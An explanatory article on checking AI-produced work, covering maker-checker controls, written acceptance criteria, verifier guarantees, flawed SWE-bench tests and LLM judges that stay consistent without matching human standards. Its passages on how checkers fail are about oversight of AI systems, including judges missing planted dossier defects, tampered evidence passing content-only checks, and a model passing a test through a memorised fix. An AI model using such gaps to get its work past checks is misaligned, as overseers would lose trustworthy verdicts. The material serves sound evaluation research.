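# Independent checking of AI-produced work: when an automated verdict can be trusted and when it needs written criteria

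## Makers, checkers and what a verdict claims

In independent checking, a person or AI system produces a piece of work, and a separate person, model or program decides whether to accept it. Banks, auditors and engineers have long worked this way, and banking calls the first party the maker and the second the checker. Independent checking matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now write programs, reports and analyses faster than people can read them, and the people who run those systems often use a second AI system to read the work. The checker's decision, called a verdict, is pass, fail or cannot assess.

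When maker and checker are both AI systems, the worth of the verdict depends on whether the checker is independent of the maker and has a stated standard it can check the work against. Software companies have borrowed the term "maker-checker" from banking. Microsoft's *Agent Factory*, a guide to building with AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by using software tools), uses it less strictly than banks do, for one way of coordinating several agents that "debate and validate outputs together".

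### The rule in banking

Under the maker-checker rule in banking, one person creates a payment request and a second person checks and approves it (Kayhan, 2024, *Why Dual Approval Matters*, an article for Citi's business customers). Once a company switches the control on, software sends each payment the control covers to a pool of approvers the company chose in advance, and the money stays in the account until one of them releases it.

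Kayhan warns that an employee may mistype an account number or an amount, or believe a fraudster's email. A thief may also steal an employee's password, or the employee may be the thief. A second approval helps in all these cases because it gives another person a chance to notice an honest mistake, and because a thief then needs either a second password or an accomplice.

The rule is one case of a wider principle, separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person controls all of it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets internal-control rules for federal agencies, asks managers in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) to assign different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle the money or goods. *Banking and Bookkeeping* (Anderson, 2020), a textbook chapter on the security of financial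 systems, traces the much older idea through double-entry bookkeeping, in which a firm enters every transaction as a credit in one book and a debit in another. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the books, and the totals had to cancel out at the end of the day, so most frauds took two people. Separation also helps accuracy, because the work of one person serves "as proof for the accuracy of another", according to FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), part of a manual for US bank examiners.

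Separating maker from checker fails when the two are separate only in name. GAO concedes that separation cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because two employees may collude. The Reserve Bank of India warned banks about a cruder failure in the use of its electronic settlement system. Each official had a smart card, but in some cases one official was using the cards of several, so the system recorded several approvals when only one person had approved. A language model that writes a report under one name and approves it under another raises the same worry.

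### The document on the checker's desk

The bank has both a second person and something for that person to check the work against. The latter is easy to overlook because in a bank it is usually already on the desk.

Anderson describes how a company buys something. A line manager decides on the purchase, and a purchasing clerk raises an order. When the goods arrive, a store clerk records them. After the supplier's invoice comes in, an accounts clerk compares it with the purchase order and the stores receipt before raising a cheque, which the accounts manager signs.

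The accounts clerk can check the invoice against the order and the receipt without judging whether it seems reasonable. If the invoice lists forty chairs and the other two both list thirty, it fails. Any other clerk with the same three papers would reach the same verdict. It also helps that neither the order nor the receipt came from the supplier, who is asking for the money.

Without those papers, the checker's job changes. In 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pass on a $7.8 million interest payment to the lenders. By mistake it wired them more than $900 million of its own money. The error was hard to see in the transfer itself because the sum was the entire outstanding principal and could pass for an early repayment. A trial court ruled in 2021 that the lenders had no constructive notice of a mistake (the law would not treat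 them as if they had known) and could keep the money. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022) reports that an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022 and held that the lenders must return $500 million. The payment was wrong because the loan had not yet matured and only the interest was due, which the transfer itself did not show. A checker could see the discrepancy at once by comparing the transfer with the payment schedule, but with the transfer alone could correctly say only that it looked like a loan repayment.

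A checker of AI work often has no written criteria to check against. Suppose a manager asks one AI system for "a good overview of our competitors' prices" and asks another to review the result. The reviewing system has the overview and perhaps the request, but nothing that states which competitors the overview had to cover, how recent the prices had to be, or what counts as a source. It can report that the overview is clear, well organised and plausible, but language models are good at producing text with those qualities whether or not the content is true. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into AI agents, identifies the fluent, confident and unsupported answer as the failure that checking by model is meant to catch.

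Some requests for AI work include a specification that the result can be checked against. For example, a programmer who asks for a bug fix can supply a test that fails now and must pass afterwards. Afoud and Wu want something similar for every task. Each request would come with a statement of what would satisfy it, in a form a machine can use, even if it gives only the expected type of answer, such as a date or a person's name. Somebody has to write that statement, and usually nobody has written one for a task like an overview of competitors' prices.

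### A verdict is a claim with three parts

"Pass" is better read as shorthand for "this work meets this criterion, on this evidence." An acceptance criterion is a written condition that the work must meet, worded so that a checker can find it true or false of the work. Evidence is what the checker itself observes of the work, not what the maker says about it. The accounts clerk's approval, written out in full, would be "This invoice agrees with the order and the receipt in quantity and price, and I have compared all three."

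If a verdict doesn't identify which version of the work was checked, someone may apply a pass for Tuesday's draft to Thursday's. If it doesn't identify the evidence, nobody can tell whether the checker ran the program or only read the maker's claim that it runs.

A missing criterion does more damage, because without one a pass has no definite meaning. If two reviewers read the same price overview, one may pass it because the writing is clear and the arithmetic adds up, while the other fails it because the prices are six months old. The reviewers answered different questions, so their verdicts don't contradict each other, and a third person who sees only the verdicts can't tell which question either reviewer had in mind. No one can show that the pass was a mistake either, because it makes no specific claim that could be false.

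People often rely on unwritten standards. When an experienced editor calls an article good without listing any criteria, the remark still seems informative to its author, because the author knows what the editor tends to notice and how often the editor's praise has held up. A stranger told only that the article is "good" lacks this knowledge. So does anyone who receives only a "pass" from a language model, unless they have studied how that model behaves on similar work.

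Even when a check has a criterion, readers can easily take a pass to mean more than it does. One of the questions that Afoud and Wu put to their system describes an Italian navigator, in English service, who explored a continent's east coast, and asks who his son was. The right answer is Sebastian Cabot. Their design includes a simple check on whether the answer occurs anywhere in the text that the system has retrieved. Suppose the system replies "John Cabot", the father. His name very likely occurs in the retrieved text, so the reply passes. The pass is accurate as a statement that the name occurs there, and becomes an error only if someone takes it to mean that the answer is right. If the verdict is reported with its criterion, the reader can see that the check only covered whether the name was in the text.

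This is one reason to want verdicts that report what was checked and on what evidence. Afoud and Wu design their system to return three things: an answer or a refusal to answer, the level of the task at which a check last rejected something, and the evidence inspected. They complain that the usual agent leaves its user with "either a plausible answer or nothing" and no way to tell the two apart. "Cannot assess" should be a possible verdict for a similar reason. A checker with no criterion, or without access to the evidence the criterion requires, has no grounds for either a pass or a fail.

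### Meeting the requirement and having the right one

A checker can correctly judge that work meets a stated requirement, and the work may still be useless because the requirement was a bad one. Software engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking that those requirements were right for the people who will use it. Afoud and Wu also make this distinction and build their system for verification. They borrow from the V-model, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. At each testing stage, the tester compares the product with something written down earlier. Unit tests cover the detailed design, integration tests cover how the parts fit together, and acceptance tests cover the requirements.

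Anderson gives a real example of a requirement that was easy to check but wrong. In the 1990s the large accounting firms adopted official US advice that staff should change their passwords every month, and made it one of the controls they press on their clients. The US standards agency later withdrew the advice because of the evidence against it, and Britain's signals intelligence agency also recommends against monthly changes. As of 2020 the auditors were still asking for them. An auditor who confirms that a company's passwords expire every thirty days has correctly verified a control that does not make the company safer.

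A requirement can also be sound but too narrow. A 1987 formal model of bookkeeping security, by the computer scientist Dave Clark and the accountant Dave Wilson, requires every transaction to leave the books in balance. A computer can test this, but as Anderson points out, the requirement doesn't stop a clerk from paying cash into the wrong account, because the books still balance.

A checker cannot fix either sort of criterion by being more careful. Whoever writes the criteria has to fix them, usually by asking the people who need the work what they need it for.

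### Programs, models and people as checkers

Three kinds of checker appear throughout the literature on AI work. A deterministic check is written as program logic, such as a test, a parser or a proof checker, and returns the same result on the same input. That result can still be wrong because, as Afoud and Wu note, the check passes any work that is wrong in a way its condition does not cover.

A model judge is a language model used as a checker, typically given the work and a question about it. It can assess things that are hard to express as program logic, such as whether a summary leaves out the main objection to a plan, but its answer is also a language model's output and may be wrong.

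A human reviewer can do the same and can also notice that the criterion itself is flawed. But people are slow and expensive, and they get tired.

### Counting wrong verdicts

Any of these checkers can pass work that does not meet the standard (a false accept) or fail work that does (a false reject). Which error is worse depends on the job. In a payment system, a false accept sends money to the wrong place, while a false reject mostly annoys the person who has to resubmit the payment.

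Someone who receives a piece of passed work wants to know how likely it is to be right. Pass reliability, the share of passed work that really meets the standard, answers that:

pass reliability = right work passed ÷ all work passed

In an invented example, 70 of 100 pieces of work are right and 30 are wrong. The checker passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
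|---|---|---|---|
| Right work | 63 | 7 (false rejects) | 70 |
| Wrong work | 6 (false accepts) | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The checker passes 69 pieces, of which 63 are right and six are wrong, so pass reliability is 63 ÷ 69, or about 91%. Without a checker, a piece picked at random would have been right 70% of the time. The checker also rejects seven good pieces.

The 91% is close to the 90% in the set-up, but only by coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. The 90% is the share of right work that passes. The 91% is the share of passed work that is right. To see what connects them, let *p* be the share of all work that is right, *a* the share of right work that the checker passes, and *b* the share of wrong work that it passes. Then:

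pass reliability = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

With *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, this gives 0.63 ÷ 0.69 again. Since *p* describes the maker, pass reliability always depends on the maker as well as the checker.

The calculation also requires somebody to have sorted the hundred pieces into 70 right and 30 wrong by some criterion. Two people with different ideas of what "right" means would sort the pieces differently, and from the same 69 passes they would get different figures for how far to trust the checker.

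## Deciding whether a program, a model or a person should check

For some tasks, it's clear what counts as right before anyone starts work. If a manager asks for the total of a column of figures, everyone who adds correctly gets the same number, so the manager doesn't have to write any criteria. But a request for "a good overview of our competitors' prices" gives almost no indication of what counts as good. Asking four questions in order is usually enough to choose a checker.

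1. Does the task itself fix the standard? A theorem to prove, a total to reproduce and a file format to follow all do. If the task does not, skip to question 4.
2. Can a program decide whether the work meets that standard? If not, skip to question 4.
3. Does the program cover what the requester cares about? If it does, run it and act on its verdict. If it covers only part, keep it for that part and take the rest to question 4.
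4. Would two competent reviewers, given only the task text, return the same verdict? If they would, a model judge or a person can check the work against the text as it stands. If they would not, somebody has to write acceptance criteria before any check runs.

The idea of comparing two reviewers comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents. The guide also describes a kind of task that fails the comparison, which Anthropic's engineers found in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises. The instructions may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one location. A reviewer who had read only the instructions would pass a correct script saved anywhere, while the tests would fail it if it were saved outside that location.

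That example also shows why to ask what the standard is before asking what a program can check. Almost any piece of work has something a program can measure, such as its length or the number of sources it cites. Someone who starts with those measurements ends up with a check that works but enforces a standard nobody asked for.

### Why some programs need no further criteria

When a program checks a total, its criterion is the line of code that compares two numbers. A proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof, has the rules of logic built in. Written criteria would only restate the code in English. Adding a language model's opinion would make the check less reliable, because the model would sometimes be wrong about things the program always gets right.

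Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, works out exactly what such a check guarantees in safety-critical engineering. Tan starts from the requirement, *R*, which is whatever the regulations or the design intent demand, usually in ordinary language. Someone with the authority to do so then approves a formalisation, *S*. This is a condition that comes out true or false for any piece of work, and it has a stated scope and a version number. A program called the verifier implements *S*, and the verifier is sound if it accepts only work for which *S* is true. For any valid input, the guarantee is then:

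the verifier accepts the work ⇒ *S* is true of the work

This statement does not depend on the maker's reliability. If a poor AI system produces the work, the verifier rejects more of it, which takes more time, but nothing that violates *S* gets through. A sound verifier may also reject good work, which Tan counts as a loss of efficiency, not of assurance.

The guarantee says nothing about *R*. Tan gives the remaining gap a symbol:

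γ = the share of accepted work that satisfies *S* but not *R*

When the verifier is sound, all accepted work satisfies *S*, so pass reliability is 100% when scored against the formalisation and 1 − γ when scored against the requirement. With a published file format, the requirement is already formal, so *S* can be *R* and γ can be zero. That is why a "yes" to each of the first three questions is enough to trust the program. In most engineering, however, *R* is a paragraph of prose, and neither a program nor a signature approving *S* can prove that *S* captures it.

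The size of γ also decides whether it is worth letting an AI system do the work at all. Suppose that rejected work goes to a fallback that does as well on those cases as the old process would have done. Tan proves that the share of work that meets the requirement then changes by

P(accept) × (*q* − γ)

where *q* is the error rate the old process would have had on the cases the verifier accepts. To take invented numbers, let the verifier accept 80% of cases, and let the old process get 5% of those wrong. If γ is 2%, results improve by 2.4 percentage points. If γ is 7%, they get worse by 1.6 points, even though the verifier never once misapplied its condition.

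A checking program misses any fault that its conditions don't cover, as happened in one run of Afoud and Wu's question-answering system. The system split a question about an Italian navigator's son into four steps. The second step returned the wrong man, and the third used that answer and returned James Cook. Both answers passed the program's checks because each was non-empty, had the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. The third step needed a region as its input and got a person, but no check compared one step with the next.

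### A stress peak in the wrong place

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The analysis had 17 units of work, and Tan set the tools and criteria for all 17 before the run. AI-made work could go forward on a program's verdict alone in only one unit. Six units used established engineering software and no AI-made material. In the other ten, a person decided, either by accepting an AI draft or by using AI material as advice.

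A verifier program checked one unit of the work, the computer-aided design (CAD) program that generates the spar's shape. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program without seeing the verifier's code. The verifier ran it, loaded the resulting file afresh and made 23 checks of features such as outlines, holes, areas and overall size. The CAD program passed all 23 on the first attempt. Tan had already tried the verifier on 32 test cases, some of them deliberately damaged versions of a good program, and it gave the expected decision every time. Tan points out that one acceptance doesn't show how often the model gets such programs right. The checks also didn't cover whether the shape suited the analysis, which Tan judged separately.

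Engineers estimate stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small elements, and a sound estimate should barely change when they make the mesh finer. So Tan's rule for the stress calculation required the stress to change by no more than 5% between the medium and the fine mesh, as well as to be below a limit. Tan expected a misleading peak where the spar is clamped at its root, and wrote the rule to leave that region out of the flange stress (the flanges are the strips along the spar's edges).

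In the run, the highest remaining flange stress was at the other end, at the tip, where the load goes in, which the rule had not allowed for. Refining the mesh raised this stress from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the finer result. Even the higher value was little more than half the limit of 469, so a program that only compared the stress with the limit would have passed the spar. Tan's program returned "not converged", and the case went to a person to judge.

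Tan had approved a formalisation with a gap that the convergence condition happened to cover. A later check at the middle of the flange, away from both ends, showed a change of only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was local. Tan still left the verdict unchanged, because an author who rewrites a criterion after seeing the result can make almost anything pass. Any better rule would have to wait for a new version and a new run. This was a single run in which Tan was author, reviewer and adjudicator, so it can show that the method is workable but not how often it works.

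### Giving the program the right evidence

A well-chosen condition is of little use if the program applies it to the wrong facts. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent finishes by announcing that it has booked a flight. The program should check for a reservation in the airline's database, because the announcement is only the agent's own statement.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system built around this distinction. The AI agents in the study change the settings of routers, the machines that direct traffic through a computer network. Each agent can see and alter only its own part of the network. A router may accept a new setting while the route it should announce never reaches the other routers, so no agent can tell from its own router whether the whole job has worked.

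EvidenceNet relies on a completion contract, which lists the properties the finished network must have and breaks each one into small observations. For each observation, the contract specifies which router to query, the exact query, how to read the reply, what counts as success and when the result goes out of date. For example, if two routers must recognise each other as neighbours, the contract requires one observation from each.

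Once the agents have finished, separate software collects the observations and records where and when it got them. The agents cannot write or edit these records. The system accepts the job only if every observation is present, comes from the right source, is still current and meets its condition. A language model then reads the whole dossier and can still reject the job, but it cannot approve one that failed any of these checks.

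For the first experiment, the researchers recorded the commands from 45 agent runs, 15 on each of three routing tasks, and replayed them on fresh copies of the network. An evaluator outside the system found that 32 of the resulting networks met every requirement and 13 did not. EvidenceNet reached the same verdict in all 45 cases. A comparison method that was given only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of the networks. Its 32 false rejections show how much the verdicts depended on observations from after the change, which it lacked.

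In the second experiment, the researchers tampered with the evidence. They replayed one successful run from each task three times under each of five conditions, which gave nine cases per condition. They compared EvidenceNet with a method that read only the content of the observations and ignored where and when they came from.

| Evidence | State of the network | Content-only method accepted | EvidenceNet accepted |
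|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Working | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| From the wrong router | Working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| One record swapped for another | Working | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected before a fault | Broken | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Collected after a fault | Broken | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The content-only method accepted nine broken networks because the observations it read were true when the software collected them. In the wrong-router and swapped-record cases, the network was working, so the method's acceptances were right by luck. EvidenceNet's refusals in those cases amount to "cannot assess". The deterministic rules did all of the checking, since the results stayed the same when the researchers removed the language model.

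The researchers then looked for something the language model could add. They took six clean dossiers and made four altered copies of each, 24 in all, with one visible defect per copy. The defects were an out-of-date snapshot, output attributed to a command that the contract didn't list, an observation that a later one contradicted, and a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. EvidenceNet's rules did not cover these defects, so all 24 copies passed them, which left the model judge as the only remaining check. The researchers tried two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, and ran each three times on every dossier. Both accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A narrow rule-based checker accepted the six clean dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones.

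The rule-based checker had an unfair advantage because the researchers wrote it for exactly those four defects. Its perfect score shows that rules catch the defects their writers foresee. The models' score is more worrying because a model judge is meant to catch what the rules leave out. But both models were small, and a stronger one might have done better. The study covers six tasks on small simulated networks with one router per agent, and it assumes that routers report their state truthfully. Its three repeats measure consistency, not performance on new cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of their model judge "remains unproven", and note that a contract with a missing requirement would let an incomplete job through.

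The collected evidence also helped with repairs. The researchers planted three configuration faults and ran each three times without repair and three times with one round of repair allowed. All nine runs without repair failed, and all nine with repair succeeded. However, the agents sent repair commands to all three routers each time, even though only one had a known fault.

Once somebody can define a fault precisely, it makes sense to have a program check for it. Afoud and Wu reached the same view from a smaller incident. Their model judge flagged an unfilled placeholder that the system had submitted as its answer and that seven deterministic checks had missed. Three lines of code were enough to catch this fault from then on. They suggest running a model judge while building a system, writing a program to detect each recurring fault it finds, and keeping the judge for questions of meaning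 that no program can settle.

### When the tests reject good work

Software tests are the obvious example of a deterministic check, and researchers have studied their errors closely. Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI system receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). To be accepted, the patched code must pass hidden tests that the old code failed and still pass those that the old code passed.

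OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tests. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500. But in 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that it would stop reporting scores on the set. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138.

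In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one particular solution. For example, one task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the description didn't request. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three bugs that the developers had fixed together. Another 5.1% had other problems.

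The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests would be concentrated there. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500 if all the others are sound. That is still a high error rate for a check that three reviewers per task had already approved.

OpenAI's other reason for stopping was that models had seen the answers in training, which made the flawed tests even more misleading. One task could be passed only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the parameter. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that an equally skilled model would fail if it had not memorized the fix.

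OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later in the year it also audited that set and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement on each, counting 200 as broken. Human engineers, five per task, counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose text called for a single space where the hidden test required two, so an AI system that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

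### When the tests accept bad work

Tests also let faults through. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and ran them against stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. If the new tests are right, γ for the original tests, in Tan's terms, is about 0.2.

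To build the new tests, Yu and colleagues first had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch those patches. This second step covers code that tests run but whose results they don't check closely enough.

The main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used one password, "secret". Twenty-five patches passed that test but would break on a password stored as a number, because they did not convert it to text first.

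Whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on what the requester wanted. Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so an auditor using OpenAI's categories might call a test for them too wide, while another team might see the same test as a repair. Adding more tests won't settle that disagreement. Somebody has to decide whether Django must handle such passwords and write the decision down.

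Extra tests can expose missed faults, but they can also reject valid alternative patches, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches. They cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, of which 45 differed in their code from the developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues try to loosen tests that are too specific, but they rely on a majority vote of three language models to decide which invented patches are wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) pairs 619 tasks with correct and incorrect patches and measures how reliably a test accepts the correct ones and rejects the incorrect ones.

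Sometimes the test is sound but the software that runs it is faulty. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of early automated repair experiments in which one of the programs under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. A reported "pass" in such a set-up may not mean that the work passed the tests.

### What maintainers accept

The gap between passing tests and satisfying requesters is largest when the requesters themselves judge the work. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge into the code. A small 2025 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already suggested that maintainers want more than passing tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was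 ready to merge.

METR then ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), with actual maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, gave their main reason: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poorly written.

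METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the tests' pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

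Some of those rejections were for faults in what the code did, and better tests might catch them. Others were about style and project conventions, which the tests were not designed to cover. A requester who cares only about behaviour can safely ignore these, but a maintainer who will have to read and change the code for years has good reason to care about them, and needs more than passing tests to decide whether the code is acceptable.

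METR assumed that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests, which seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. METR had a little evidence for this assumption: maintainers looked at 31 failing patches on 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. Those patches were not a random sample, though. OpenAI's engineers also judged whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular failing patch, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failing patches, the 24-point gap is somewhat too large. The finding about patches that passed doesn't depend on this assumption.

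The study has other limits. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would have had a chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may well be different for current models.

### When no program can decide

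A model judge or a person checks what a program cannot. Anthropic suggests using model judges with written rubrics for much of the checking of research reports and conversations. These judges' verdicts can vary between runs, so Anthropic also advises regularly comparing them with experts' verdicts.

Tan is stricter about safety-critical work, which can be accepted on a model's score only if there is a steady stream of similar cases, a fixed version of the AI system that produces the work, and a large sample with trusted labels. In the simplest case, reviewers would need to examine 299 accepted pieces and find every one correct before anyone could say, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of accepted work is wrong. A one-off design can never supply such a sample, so an authorised person has to decide whether to accept it.

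The two positions differ mainly because the stakes are different. A company comparing two versions of a customer-service agent can tolerate a judge that is sometimes wrong, while an aircraft manufacturer can't. But Tan claims only that the record will show who decided and on what grounds, not that a person will be right. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches their own projects had already merged, so expert reviewers can disagree about the same work.

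Many jobs can be split between checkers. When an agent handles a refund, a program can confirm from the company's records that the money went out, and a model judge with a rubric can assess whether the agent explained the decision clearly. If a reviewer looks only at what the program leaves out, any requirement missing from both the program's list and the reviewer's goes unchecked, so Tan wants someone to confirm that the two lists together cover the whole job.

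The table applies the four questions to eight kinds of work.

| Work | Does the task fix the standard? | Who or what should check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a stated theorem | Yes | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the theorem the requester meant |
| Total of a ledger | Yes | Program that recomputes it (and could have produced it) | Whether the entries are right |
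| Conversion to a published file format | Yes | Format validator | Whether the content survived the conversion |
| Bug fix with tests | In part | Tests, then a maintainer or a model judge with written criteria | Behaviour that no test examines |
| Change to a computer network | Yes, once there is a completion contract | Program working from fresh observations | Properties missing from the contract |
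| Shape of an aircraft part | Yes, once engineers approve a specification | Program that measures the part, then an engineer | Whether the part suits its purpose in ways the specification omits |
| Overview of competitors' prices | No | Model judge with written criteria, compared regularly with expert verdicts | Whether the criteria cover what the reader needs |
| Decision to accept an unresolved safety finding | No | Authorised person who records the reasons | Whether the decision is right |

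## What goes wrong when a checker has no written criteria

An overview of competitors' prices needs written criteria before anyone checks it, but the requester can skip writing them. If someone asks a language model whether the overview is good, the model will still return a verdict, usually with a confident paragraph of reasons. It may well return the same verdict the next time, and people tend to take that as a sign that the verdict is right.

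### Steady verdicts that drift from what people want

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested an LLM judge on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with hand-written criteria. In the full set-up, the judge received the instruction, the response, a reference answer worth top marks, and criteria describing what earned each score from 1 to 5. It wrote feedback and then gave a score. The researchers repeated the test without the criteria, without the reference answer, and without either.

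Two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, scored every response five times. The researchers then calculated how closely each judge's average scores followed human scores (a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match) and how closely its five scores agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is random scoring).

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o: match with people | GPT-4o: match with itself | Llama: match with people | Llama: match with itself |
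|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria alone lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments by 0.075 but did not change its self-agreement, meaning how consistent its verdicts were across repeated runs. Removing both the criteria and the reference answer cut GPT-4o's correlation by more than a quarter and Llama's by nearly half, while GPT-4o's self-agreement fell by only 0.012. Rerunning GPT-4o would therefore have revealed almost none of the decline.

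A judge with no written criteria gives nearly the same scores from run to run, presumably because it applies its own standard for a good response and that standard hardly changes. Running the judge again tests how stable the standard is, but not whether anyone else shares it.

GPT-4o's consistency across repeated runs also depended on the written feedback. When it gave only a score, removing both aids lowered its self-agreement from 0.912 to 0.833. Having it write out its reasons raised self-agreement to 0.896, but raised its correlation with people's scores only from 0.422 to 0.487. Asking a judge for written reasons can therefore hide the inconsistency that repeated runs might otherwise have revealed.

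Both judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models. The closest recent study, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to mark answers to questions from Taiwanese national exams. For 12 questions, the judges marked the same answers with the full marking scheme, with only the official answer, and with only the question. Lin calculated the share of variation in scores that came from real differences between answers rather than differences between judges. This share was 0.880 with the full scheme, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with only the question. The judges also marked more generously when they had only the question, by 7.4% of full marks.

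The newer judges therefore still needed a standard, but the official answer was enough. Yamauchi and colleagues, by contrast, found that criteria mattered more than the reference answer. The tasks probably explain the difference. Most exam questions have a right answer, which the official key gives. In an open-ended task, the reference is one good response among many, and a judge has to guess which of its features made it good.

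Lin had no human markers, so the study can't show whether the scores moved away from those people would give. It does offer another reason to distrust stable scores. On six further questions, mostly free-form writing with no published marking scheme, the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark. Their scores varied less between runs on these questions than on any other group, because "a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable". The answers may have been equally good, but repeated runs would look the same if the judges couldn't tell the answers apart.

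Asking several different models doesn't solve the problem either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a panel of five AI judges from three providers. Another model, which saw no human ratings, rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their ratings came no closer to the human ones. On two other datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor their agreement with humans rose by as much as the researchers had required in advance.

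### The judge's own standard

A judge that gives consistent verdicts without being given a standard must be using one from another source. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed a task to reveal what that standard covered. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, planted security problems in each, and wrote reports on them, some correct and some with a single flaw. Three current Claude models judged the reports, and each had the full inventory of the system.

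Without written criteria, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that left out one of the planted problems (100% for Sonnet 5.5, 83% for Haiku 5.5 and 75% for Opus 5.5). The judges had the information they needed to notice the omission, but they had not been told that a report must be complete. With six hand-written checks for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report of every type and still passed 96% of the correct ones.

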